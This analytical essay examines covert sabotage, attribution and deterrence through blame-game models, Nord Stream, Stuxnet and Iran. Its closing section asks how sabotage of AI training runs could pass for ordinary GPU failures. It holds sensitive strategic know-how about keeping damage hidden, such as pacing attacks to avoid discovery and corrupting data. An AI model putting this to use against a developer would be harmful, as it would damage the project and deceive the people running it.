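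A victim that knows who attacked it always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if what it loses by staying silent (N) is greater than what it loses by assigning blame (c). If N is 2 and c is 3, for example, it stays silent. If a public outcry raises N to 4, it blames the attacker, even though this does the attacker no harm.

A victim that is not knowledgeable should blame A if:

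v > (C − n)/(g + C)

With g = 2, C = 4 and n = 1, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure that A is vulnerable. If public pressure raises n to 2.5, the threshold falls to 25%. Edwards and colleagues call a victim confident when v, the probability it assigns to A being vulnerable, is above the threshold.

An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable attacker that expects blame attacks only if G is greater than l. If B is neither knowledgeable nor confident, A risks blame only to the extent that it has misjudged B, so it attacks if k is below G/l. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 10 from blame, it attacks if it puts the chance that B is knowledgeable below 30%. The possible outcomes are:

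| Attacker | Victim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Knowledgeable or confident | Attack and blame if G > l, otherwise no attack |
| Vulnerable | Neither | Attack without blame if k < G/l, otherwise no attack |
| Not vulnerable | Knowledgeable | Attack, with blame only if N > c |
| Not vulnerable | Not knowledgeable | Attack, with blame only if the victim is confident |

Tolerating attacks can therefore be an equilibrium in every row except the top one. In those rows, the victim would do worse by speaking out, even if it dislikes the result.

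Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution. That is true against an invulnerable attacker, whom no evidence will deter. The conclusion seems too strong for the second row, where the victim could stop the attack in the example above by convincing the attacker that k is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Edwards and colleagues also argue that conflict would be more stable if both sides had better attribution, because a state that can't identify its attackers may decide to strike first.

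The historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Syria's silence makes sense if blaming Israel would have hurt Syria more than saying nothing, but nobody measured the harm from either choice. The American response to Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee fits the third row. The US government blamed Russia under growing public pressure, even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would work.

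The model also treats the victim as a single player, whereas Sony suffered the attack and only the US government could retaliate. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, describes cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve, because companies can help with detection and attribution but cannot impose sanctions. The blame game supports this only partly, because a determined government will accept worse consequences from blaming an attacker, but its resolve does not make the attacker vulnerable to blame.

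### Threats that nobody can check

An attacker's vulnerability depends partly on how hard the victim can hit back, which the attacker often doesn't know. Demonstrating a cyber weapon would let the target fix the flaw it exploits, so a government usually has to claim to be strong without proving it, which a weak government can also do.

In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) model one attacker and a defender whose retaliation is either strong or weak. The defender announces its strength, truthfully or not, and the attacker decides whether to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence of an attack and decides whether to retaliate.

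The defender can't always tell the truth in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every announcement, either a weak defender would gain by claiming to be strong or a strong one would gain by claiming to be weak. Announcements can still carry some information if strong defenders always claim strength and weak ones sometimes bluff. In one example from an earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), such announcements reduce the probability of an attack from 77% to 72% and leave the defender better off.

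Welburn and colleagues also find an equilibrium they call counter-intuitive, in which the defender gains by encouraging attacks. In their example, an unanswered attack lowers the defender's payoff by 1. Announcements raise the probability of an attack from 26% to 73%, yet the defender's average payoff improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249.

A defender that has claimed to be strong retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so the attacker expects retaliation whether or not it attacks. By their figures, the attacker therefore attacks 96% of the time after a claim of strength, compared with 31% after an admission of weakness. The share of retaliation that hits an attacker who did nothing, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.6 each time, falls from 60% to 14%. Most attacks also target defenders that have claimed strength, and a truly strong one gets back 0.9 of its loss by retaliating. A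 strong defender's payoff rises from −0.260 to −0.118, while a weak defender's falls to −0.311.

This result depends on retaliation making up for most of the damage. With the same figures, there is also an equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks and the defender always retaliates, and the defender's payoff is even higher, at −0.236. In a patent race, however, hurting the winner would seldom give the loser back 90% of what it lost. For sabotage in a contest, the more relevant finding is that threats nobody can check may deter some attacks but never all of them. The model also ends after one attack, so failing to carry out a threat doesn't hurt the defender's reputation.

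### Reasons for silence

In the longer term, concern for its reputation gives a weak victim a reason to say nothing. If a government names its attacker and then does nothing, other potential attackers learn that it can't or won't respond, which they would have to guess if it had kept the attack secret.

A victim may also want to protect its sources. Suppose an intelligence agency identifies a saboteur by tapping a phone. Publishing the recording would convince the public, but the saboteur would then know to change phones, and the agency would lose a tap that might have prevented several later attacks. Accusing the saboteur without publishing the evidence protects the source but may not persuade anyone. After the Sony hack, outside experts doubted that North Korea was responsible until the FBI released more evidence.

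Retaliation can also set a precedent or start a wider conflict. Edwards and colleagues note that the United States considers economic espionage illegitimate and may therefore be reluctant to answer Chinese espionage in kind. It indicted individual hackers instead, which may have been the best option even if it had little effect on them or their government.

A victim can end up helping to hide an attack because it fears a wider conflict. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that rivals may collude to keep a covert intervention secret without agreeing to do so. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. US intelligence knew, but Washington did not publicise it. Exposure could have led the American public to demand action against the Soviet Union, and neither government wanted a much larger war. By staying quiet, each side also showed the other that it wanted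 to keep the conflict limited.

The blame game can represent this by making the government's loss from silence depend on who knows about the attack. Suppose the victim's government loses 1 by staying silent while the attack is secret, 5 by staying silent once the public knows, and 3 by blaming the saboteur. It will stay silent while the attack is secret and blame the saboteur if the public finds out. Secrecy therefore protects the saboteur even when the victim knows who it is.

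Carson's argument is strongest when both sides fear something far worse than the covert act, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Korea. A victim about to lose a contest for good has less reason to spare its rival. Collusion also fails if someone else can reveal the secret, such as a journalist or a private security company that investigates the same hack.

### When everyone sees through the denial

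Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey is the New Black* (2018) that covert operations were often less plausibly deniable in the past than people assume, and that they can still be useful as open secrets. A visible but unacknowledged operation can intimidate an opponent, and the ambiguity can make it harder to respond. When soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in 2014, Russia at first denied that they were its troops. Few governments believed the denial, but it may have given those that wanted to avoid a confrontation a reason to wait.

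Carson argues that deniability works by keeping the public from learning what both governments know. The historians Cormac and Aldrich argue that it can work even when the public knows too, because an official admission would be harder to ignore than an obvious lie.

Justin Canfil is more sceptical, arguing in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) that states may no longer benefit from using proxies for cyberattacks, such as hackers who work for a government without belonging to it. A proxy protects its sponsor only if the victim insists on proof of the link between them, and the victim can decide not to. Edwards and colleagues (2017) give an example from 2008, when the group Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza. Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for every such attack, whoever carried it out. Hamas could no longer protect itself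 by blaming another group, and Edwards and colleagues report that it usually restrained Islamic Jihad afterwards.

But a victim that stops asking for proof will sometimes punish the wrong party. In 2007, a large cyberattack disrupted Estonia's internet. Many people blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and Estonia eventually fined one of its own citizens, an ethnic Russian. The case shows why a government might hesitate to retaliate against another state on suspicion alone, although the fine does not rule out Russian involvement. Baliga and colleagues also showed that when there are several suspects, punishing an innocent one does nothing to deter that suspect.

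Israel could easily strike Hamas, its neighbour, and was willing to do so. But when a victim would prefer not to act, even an unconvincing denial is useful if it gives the victim an excuse.

### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes, which Russia and its partners had built to carry gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. Russia and Western governments agreed that the explosions were sabotage, but three years later nobody had claimed responsibility, according to mfor.hu's *Újabb fordulat az Északi Áramlat felrobbantásának ügyében*, which draws on a Reuters report.

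The Nord Stream explosions were easy to detect, but attributing them took years. Western suspicion first fell on Moscow, though governments did not formally blame it. President Putin accused the United States and Britain, and both denied it. This account comes from DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream*, based on BBC reporting. Sweden closed its investigation in February 2024 for lack of jurisdiction. Denmark also closed its investigation, but Germany continued.

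German investigators allege that a team of seven people used forged documents to charter a yacht, the Andromeda, in the German port of Rostock, and that divers planted explosives on the pipes. Italian police made the first arrest in August 2025, almost three years after the explosions. They detained Serhii Kuznetsov, a former Ukrainian special forces officer who was on holiday with his family. Italy extradited him to Germany that November.

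Prosecutors charged Kuznetsov on 1 July 2026. They allege that he led the team and that it acted on orders from Ukrainian state agencies. Kuznetsov and the Ukrainian government deny involvement. The Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* reports that his trial, the first over the explosions, opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. The charges include complicity in a war crime, because the pipelines were civilian infrastructure.

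In December 2025, before the trial, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on Kuznetsov's appeal against his detention and found it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the explosions. The context pointed to Ukraine, according to a *Der Spiegel* report that the Bulgarian broadcaster Eurocom (2026) summarised. The defence argued that the pipelines were a legitimate military target because they helped to fund Russia's army, and that Kuznetsov had immunity for acts he carried out as a soldier. The judges rejected both arguments, holding that the pipelines mainly served civilians and that, in what they considered an intelligence operation, Kuznetsov had not acted as a combatant.

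A Polish court, by contrast, refused to extradite a second suspect, the diver Volodymyr Zhuravliov, whom Polish police had detained in September 2025. It refused because the sabotage could count as a justified act in Ukraine's defence against Russia. So judges who assume the same culprit can still disagree about whether anyone deserves punishment. Croatian police arrested Zhuravliov again in August 2026, and a local court approved his extradition. An appeal court overturned that decision on 23 November and asked Germany for more information, according to a statement by his lawyers reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Croatian court overturns extradition ruling against Ukrainian suspect in Nord Stream sabotage*. Zhuravliov denies taking part.

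No court has yet ruled on anyone's guilt. On 27 October, the Hamburg court rejected the defence's argument that Kuznetsov could not have a fair trial because Ukrainian military secrecy rules prevented him from speaking freely. According to *Следствие подвели* (Boikov and Kostina, 2026), an article in the Russian daily *Izvestia*, the court had held almost a third of its planned sittings by early December, and the trial was due to run until June 2027.

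Governments have responded much less forcefully than courts. The German government has avoided commenting on the trial, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Russian outlet Vzglyad (2026). No government appears to have announced sanctions or retaliation against Ukraine over the explosions.

The blame game suggests why Germany might prefer to say little. Germany would have much to lose by blaming Ukraine, because it is one of Ukraine's closest allies and wants it to withstand Russia's invasion. Blaming Ukraine would also help the opposition party Alternative for Germany, which uses the case to demand an end to aid for Kyiv and a return to cheap Russian gas. Germany loses less by staying silent than it would have if the explosions had cut off its heating, because Russia had already stopped the gas through Nord Stream 1 some weeks earlier and Nord Stream 2 had never opened.

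Russia, by contrast, was already at war with Ukraine, so it had few ordinary punishments left to threaten. In the model's terms, Ukraine was close to invulnerable to Russian blame over this attack, whether or not it was responsible.

Deniability probably helped to keep the German response small. If Ukraine had openly claimed the attack in 2022, the German government could hardly have left the matter to prosecutors for years. But Germany would have had the same interest in supporting Ukraine, and it might still have chosen a mild response. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the restraint was due to Ukraine's denial and how much to that interest.

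The German case shows that a government can't always keep an awkward attribution quiet. In the blame game, one player both investigates the attack and decides whether to assign blame. In Germany, by contrast, prosecutors publicly accused Ukrainian state agencies while ministers avoided the subject. The collusion Carson describes is harder to maintain in a country where the courts can act without the government's approval.

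Even a conviction might not establish who gave the order. Anews' *German court orders Nord Stream sabotage trial of former Ukrainian officer* (2026) cites some media reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's army chief at the time, oversaw the operation without President Zelensky's knowledge. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Zelensky had approved it verbally. Zelensky has always denied that Ukraine was involved in the explosions.

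## What secrecy costs the saboteur

Besides spending money on concealment, which the earlier worked example included, a hidden saboteur usually has to work more slowly, do less damage at a time and accept less control over the result. Its method of attack can become useless as soon as the victim discovers it, and the saboteur can't openly demand anything in return for stopping.

### Speed, intensity and control

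Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) studies subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in the victim's own systems. A spy might take a job at a factory and damage its machinery in a way that looks like an accident. A hacker can do much the same through the factory's computers. Both depend on a system that somebody else designed and can repair.

Maschmeyer argues that covert attacks involve a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is how badly the attack hurts each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's hold over the system and over what the attack does to it. Attackers who hurry learn less about the system and make more mistakes. Doing more damage requires wider access, which gives more people a chance to notice the attack. A precise effect may take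 years of preparation.

At best, an attacker can maximise two of speed, power and control. A fast and powerful attack is unreliable, a fast and controlled one is weak, and a powerful and controlled one is very slow. Maschmeyer's example of a slow attack is the Stuxnet worm, which took about five years to develop.

Maschmeyer tested the argument on five attacks on Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all attributed to groups sponsored by Russia. Ukraine should have been a fairly easy target, because Russian spies had penetrated its institutions and many of its industrial plants used Russian technology. He drew on forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews with 23 people in Ukraine.

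| Attack | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted computers days before a presidential election | Staff restored service from backups and the vote went ahead |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of Kyiv | The attackers made a mistake, and power returned in 75 minutes |
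| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cut its GDP by about 0.5% | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia, and led to US sanctions |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked the data of about 200 targets | It was too small to matter |

Maschmeyer thinks that only NotPetya measurably shifted the balance of power, and that its scale was an accident. Even after NotPetya, Ukraine kept its pro-European course.

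The best evidence for the trade-off comes from comparing NotPetya with BadRabbit, because the same group made both and reused much of the code. The group spent twice as long preparing BadRabbit and controlled it much better, but BadRabbit reached only a tiny fraction as many targets as NotPetya.

The two attacks on the power grid fit the theory less well. The group spent a year longer preparing the second attack, yet it caused a shorter blackout. Maschmeyer attributes this to the second attack's greater ambition, since it could in theory have caused lasting physical damage. But if failures support the theory whether the attack was hurried or well prepared, it is hard to say what would count against it. None of the five cases tested his prediction that greater speed alone reduces intensity and control, and he called for statistical studies of more attacks.

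The selection problem described earlier applies here too. All five attacks became public, so a saboteur who achieved speed, intensity and control without anyone noticing would not be among them. The victims knew something was wrong once their screens or lights went out. Maschmeyer's argument is about staying hidden until the damage begins. A saboteur who wants the damage itself to pass for bad luck faces a further limit on intensity.

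### Whether open attacks have the same limits

Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepted the trade-offs but denied that they are unique to secret attacks, since American bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that a bomb's destructive power depends on physics, so its owner can calculate the force in advance. The bomb also still explodes if the victim knows it is coming, whereas a hacker relies on a weakness that the victim can remove. This difference is real, but an owner who knows a bomb's force may still not know how long it will delay a programme.

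Healey also proposed secrecy as a fourth variable, since some attackers work hard to stay hidden and others hardly try. Maschmeyer prefers to treat secrecy as a threshold, because an attack the victim discovers too early fails altogether. Healey's version is more useful for comparing covert with overt attacks, since it allows for an attacker that gives up some secrecy to gain something else.

Healey and Maschmeyer also disagree about scale. Healey pointed to the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian spies gained access to 18,000 organisations through one supplier and exploited more than a hundred of them. He also argued that many small attacks can add up. Maschmeyer answered that hitting more targets makes an attack harder to control and its benefit to the attacker less clear.

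Healey's point about small attacks seems the stronger of the two in a race. Five separate delays of one month might each look negligible, but together they could decide who finishes first. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a rival, eroding its strength and overthrowing its government. He finds that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. That seriously limits a state that wants to change a rival's foreign policy, but a contestant may only need to erode a rival's strength. However, according to a Lawfare review, Maschmeyer's later book argues that cyber attacks are often less effective than older methods of subversion, and sometimes more likely to escalate a conflict.

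### Losing the method

Once one victim has found and repaired a weakness, every other potential victim that hears about it can do the same. Suppose an attacker can use a secret method now against a target worth 20, or save it for a target worth 80 next year. If using it now has a 40% chance of exposing it, the expected loss is 32, which is more than the 20 gained, so the attacker should wait. A state with a supply of missiles has less reason to save them, because missiles of the same type can work next year even if the enemy has already seen one.

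Victims also learn from attacks that succeed. The Ukrainian power company that restored electricity quickly in 2016 had studied the attack of the previous year. The attackers had spent 31 months preparing, but by the time they struck, the company had become better at recovering.

Discovery can also make an attacker less cautious. Maschmeyer describes a group, probably linked to the Chinese government, that was spying on a small scale through Microsoft's mail servers. When a security company published details of the operation, the group responded by attacking many more victims. This was espionage, but a saboteur who is about to lose access has the same reason to use it quickly. A victim that announces its discovery before repairing the weakness could therefore suffer more damage.

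### A fault that nobody finds

In return for all this, hidden sabotage can continue for as long as the victim fails to recognise it. A made-up example shows when this is worth having. A saboteur breaks some of a rival's machines every month. If it breaks 10, the victim has only a 1% chance of discovering the sabotage that month, because the losses look like ordinary wear. The monthly chance is 4% for 20 machines, 16% for 40 and 64% for 80. The sabotage stops when the victim discovers it. The expected totals are:

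| Machines broken per month | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 114 | 701 |
| 20 | 58 | 194 | 496 |
| 40 | 102 | 219 | 250 |
| 80 | 119 | 125 | 125 |

In this example, a saboteur with three months should do heavy damage and accept that the victim will probably notice, while one with ten years should break ten machines a month. An open strike that destroyed 300 machines on the first day would do more damage within a year than any of the covert plans, but much less over ten years than the slowest of them. The example leaves out repairs, which would favour the attack closest to the deadline.

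Maschmeyer reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He expects cyber operations to become less attractive as a goal becomes more important and urgent, and to work best in long rivalries with low stakes. A contestant about to lose a valuable prize has high stakes and little time, so by his reasoning such operations would be less attractive to it.

The Fast16 malware seems to have been an attempt at patient sabotage. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, its makers built it to tamper with computer simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to hold back nuclear weapons research. A summary on Kim Zetter's site Zero Day (2026) explains that it gave engineers false data so that they would think their tests were failing. Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* reports that researchers discovered the malware years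 ago but analysed it only recently.

Fast16's target was probably Iran, but researchers have not proved this. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) reports the view that the malware was probably American and came years before Stuxnet, while Zetter dates it to the same period. The delay it caused is also hard to measure, because wrong answers leave no broken machines to count.

False results can make people distrust good equipment and competent colleagues. Suppose sabotage corrupts 5 of a team's 100 simulations. If the team suspects nothing, it relies on 5 wrong results. If it learns of the sabotage but can't tell which results are wrong, it has to repeat all 100, and it may doubt the new ones too. Discovery can add to the victim's losses for a time, even though it ends the saboteur's access.

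### A threat needs an author

Secrecy makes it difficult to use sabotage as a threat. To get a rival to give something up, an attacker has to convince it that refusing will bring more harm and that agreeing will end the harm. Suppose a programme is worth 60 to its owner and sabotage has already done 30 in damage. A believable threat of another 80 in damage would persuade the owner to stop. If the owner thinks the first loss was bad luck, it expects no more and carries on.

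An attacker can make demands under a false name, as the hackers did when they told Sony to withhold a film. But the film mocked North Korea's leader, so the demand pointed to a culprit. A demand that Iran stop enriching uranium would have left equally few suspects.

When a saboteur makes no demand, people who agree on the culprit may still disagree about the message, which would leave a target government with little idea what to concede. Maschmeyer found that some analysts read the attacks on Ukraine's power grid as a warning to the United States and NATO, while others thought Russia was reminding Ukraine of its vulnerability. Some took NotPetya as a message to companies that did business in Ukraine.

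An article in War on the Rocks raises a related doubt about whether cyber attacks do enough harm to count as serious threats. In the simulations it describes, players, including national security experts, seldom escalated in response to cyber attacks alone. Like Carson, the article suggests that secrecy spares politicians public pressure to respond. This mild reaction protects a saboteur but also makes its threats less frightening.

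An attacker that wants concessions has to give up some deniability, or run a separate, open campaign of threats and hope that the rival connects the threats to the sabotage.

### Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

Iran's uranium enrichment programme has suffered both covert and overt attacks. The United States and Israel were mainly responsible for Stuxnet, the best-known covert attack, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). The Bush administration feared that enrichment would lead to nuclear weapons, and Israel was pressing for military action. Another American attack seemed politically impossible after the invasion of Iraq, but negotiations might fail or do too little to reassure Israel. President Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option.

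In the late 2000s, Stuxnet made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant break down while the control room showed normal readings. Aanonsen, drawing on the journalist David Sanger, reports that the plant's managers were convinced that human error had caused the damage.

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* concluded that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge at the plant, but that it may have worked for a while if they wanted to break a limited number and stay hidden.

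Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program differ widely. American officials claimed that it set Iran back by eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in *Inquiries Journal*. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), concluded that it at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), called the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggested that Iran may even have benefited.

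If Natanz had 9,000 centrifuges that each did the same amount of work, losing 1,000 of them for a year would reduce that year's output by about 11%, or between one and two months of production. For the official figure of eighteen months to be right, nearly all of the delay would have to come from other effects, such as engineers shutting down machines while they looked for the fault or postponing an expansion. Such effects are plausible when nobody understands why machines are failing, but they are much harder to measure than broken centrifuges.

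Barzashka argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that Iran then corrected, and that the number of centrifuges rose after the attack was discovered, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). She also thought the attack was badly timed because Iran was not about to produce weapons-grade uranium in 2009 or 2010, Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* reports. If it had been, a delay could have given other countries time to act.

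The growth of Iran's uranium stockpile rules out a crippling attack by Stuxnet, but not a delay of several months. According to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, the stockpile of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, an average increase of about 1,490 kg a year. If Iran lost six months of production at that rate because of Stuxnet, the stockpile would have reached about 9,000 kg without the attack, and growth would have been rapid in either case.

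VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, detected Stuxnet on 17 June 2010 because it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond Natanz. Its makers had spent years on precision, but they still lost control of it in the way Maschmeyer describes.

Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) compares a complex earlier version of the attack with a simpler later one and concludes that the makers had also relaxed their secrecy considerably. Langner suggests that between 2008 and 2009 they came to see the campaign as a field experiment with a new kind of weapon, so that delaying Iran was no longer their only aim. If so, they were willing to trade secrecy for other benefits, which supports Healey's view of secrecy as a fourth variable.

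Iran's response was slow and indirect. President Ahmadinejad acknowledged in 2010 that malicious software had affected some centrifuges. According to Aanonsen, several researchers believe that the attack led Iran to build up its own cyber forces, which later carried out major attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* points out that no state has claimed Stuxnet was a use of force under international law, although many lawyers argue that it was. Iran therefore never had to decide in public whether to respond to Stuxnet as an act of war.

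### The open strikes

In June 2025 the attackers no longer hid who they were. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June, and both governments announced their attacks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the centrifuges at Natanz had probably been severely damaged, if not destroyed, and that he expected very significant damage at Fordow.

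Officials soon disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was probably closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Inspectors could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which was about 440 kg before the attacks. The stock mattered as much as the centrifuges because Iran might have moved it to safety.

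Iran retaliated at once, firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and killing about 30 people. After the American strikes, it also fired missiles at a US air base in Qatar, but it gave warning beforehand and killed nobody. The Iranian government said the attacks on Iran had killed more than 1,000 people. A ceasefire began on 24 June, but Iran then suspended its cooperation with the international inspectors.

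Iran and the United States fought again in 2026, with bombs and blockades, according to NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* By the middle of the year they were negotiating a further 60-day ceasefire and still had not agreed on Iran's nuclear programme.

Estimates of the delay caused by the open strikes range from a few months to about two years, similar to those for Stuxnet, even though the strikes did far more physical damage. The strikes also weaken Maschmeyer's contrast between predictable weapons and unpredictable hacking. American planners could calculate the force of their bombs, but even though the attack was public, they could not be sure how much equipment had survived underground or how quickly Iran would rebuild.

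### Why Iran cannot settle the comparison

The two cases differ most clearly in how Iran reacted. It made no immediate military response to Stuxnet, but it fired missiles within hours or days of the open strikes. However, the attacks differed in more than secrecy, since Stuxnet was a cyberattack and the strikes were physical. Iran may have reacted more strongly to the strikes because it knew who the attackers were, because they had killed people, or because its leaders could not hide the explosions from the public. Two cases alone do not show how much each reason mattered.

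The targets also differed. By 2025 Iran had more advanced centrifuges, a deeply buried plant at Fordow and a large stock of highly enriched uranium, so a month's delay was worth more to its opponents than it had been in 2009. The attackers in 2025 also wanted more than a delay, since Israel bombed missile sites and killed military commanders and scientists. Iran's retaliation was a response to those attacks as well as to the strikes on its nuclear programme.

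The earlier attack could also have influenced the later one. If Barzashka is right, Iran repaired its weaknesses after Stuxnet, which made another covert attack harder and perhaps an open strike more attractive. If Stuxnet allowed more time for negotiations, as its supporters might argue, some of its value depends on how diplomats used that time. Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in November 2013, but nobody knows whether it would have done so earlier or later without the sabotage.

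Lindsay argues that covert cyber attacks appeal most when deterrence is working, meaning that the attacker avoids open force because it fears the consequences. He also thinks that their complexity favours stronger states over weaker ones. On his account, the United States chose Stuxnet over bombs because it did not want a war, and it accepted a smaller effect as a result.

### Sabotage in place of war

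Peter Schram, a political scientist, models this choice in *Hassling* (2021) and *When Capabilities Backfire* (2022). Hassling is his term for low-level operations that slow a rising rival. In the first model, a state can use hassling instead of a preventive war, which it would start because it expects to be weaker later. In the second, having better means of disruption can leave a state worse off.

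The following payoffs are made up and much simpler than Schram's models, but they show how both results can arise. A state can accept its rival's programme, sabotage it or go to war:

| Outcome | The state's payoff | The rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has no programme | 100 | 50 |
| The programme continues unhindered | 20 | 100 |
| The state goes to war | 40 | 10 |
| The state sabotages it with poor tools | 35 | 80 |
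| The state sabotages it with good tools | 50 | 60 |

Suppose first that the programme already exists and the rival won't give it up. With poor tools, the state prefers war, which gives it a payoff of 40, to sabotage, which gives it 35. With good tools, sabotage gives it 50, so it prefers sabotage. Better tools therefore prevent the war, and they also raise the rival's payoff from 10 to 60. Bush's search for a third option between attacking Iran and relying on diplomacy resembles this case.

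Now suppose the rival has not yet started the programme and can decide whether to. If the state has poor tools, the rival expects war and does not start the programme, so the state gets 100. If the state has good tools, the rival expects only sabotage and starts the programme, because 60 is more than 50. The state's payoff then falls to 50. The state would have been better off without the new tools, because they removed its reason to carry out the threat of war.

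This result depends on the rival knowing about the tools. If the rival believes the state can choose only between war and poor sabotage, it still expects war and stays out. A state may therefore want to hide its ability to carry out an attack as well as the attack itself. Stuxnet's discovery made that harder, because every government with a secret programme learned that its opponents might have an alternative to bombing the programme.

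Better sabotage may also postpone a war without removing the reason for it. The example ends after one act of sabotage, but a real rival can repair its machines and improve its defences, so the next round may achieve less. If the state's payoff from sabotage falls below 40, it again prefers war. Fifteen years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the open strikes on Iran, and in that time Iran moved much of what could still be sabotaged deeper underground.

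## Telling sabotage from ordinary failure in an AI project

The managers at Natanz blamed human error for the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke. An AI developer would have even more innocent explanations, because the machines that train large AI models often break down. Training means running one calculation for weeks or months on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs). These usually have to work in step, so one faulty chip can stop all the others.

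### How often training fails anyway

The best-known count of interruptions in AI training comes from Meta's 2024 report on its language model Llama 3. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and automatic recovery kept the loss of training time below 10%.

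*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Of the 678 interruptions the paper lists, GPU memory faults caused 23%, software bugs caused 7%, and 1% had no known cause. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes.

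Large clusters fail often mostly because they have so many parts. If each network link lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, a cluster with 100,000 links will have one fail about every 26 minutes, in line with an estimate that *MCCL* (2026) cites. Small clusters fail less often only because they contain less equipment. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster with 504 GPUs, a somewhat higher rate per GPU than during Llama 3's training.

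Meta's list of causes doesn't include sabotage. If a saboteur damaged one of these runs unnoticed, Meta would have recorded the damage as a memory fault or a software bug.

### Damage that shows and damage that looks like bad luck

How soon a developer notices a problem depends on the kind of damage:

| Damage | When the developer notices | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed building or power supply | At once | An accidental fire or power failure |
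| Crash | Within seconds or minutes | One of the day's routine hardware faults |
| Slowdown | Within minutes or hours | A congested network or a worn part |
| Wrong calculations | When results look odd | A defective chip |
| Corrupted training data | When the model performs badly, or never | Poor data or a bad research idea |

Recognising a crash as sabotage is much harder than noticing it. Salpekar and colleagues tested a tool for finding the server that has stopped a training run. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Engineers can learn from it which machine to remove, but not whether someone tampered with it. With 80 failures a day, they are unlikely to investigate each one.

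Crashes that blend in with ordinary ones do little harm. If failures are independent, chance would make a crash count like Llama 3's vary by about 20 either way. Each interruption delayed Meta by less than 19 minutes on average, so 20 extra crashes would have added about six hours to a 54-day run. A saboteur who wanted to delay the project by weeks would have to cause far more crashes, or a different kind of damage.

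Some faults raise no error message. Over three months on 9,600 GPUs, a monitoring system at ByteDance recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, in which performance got worse without a clear fault signal. *MCCL* cites research in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

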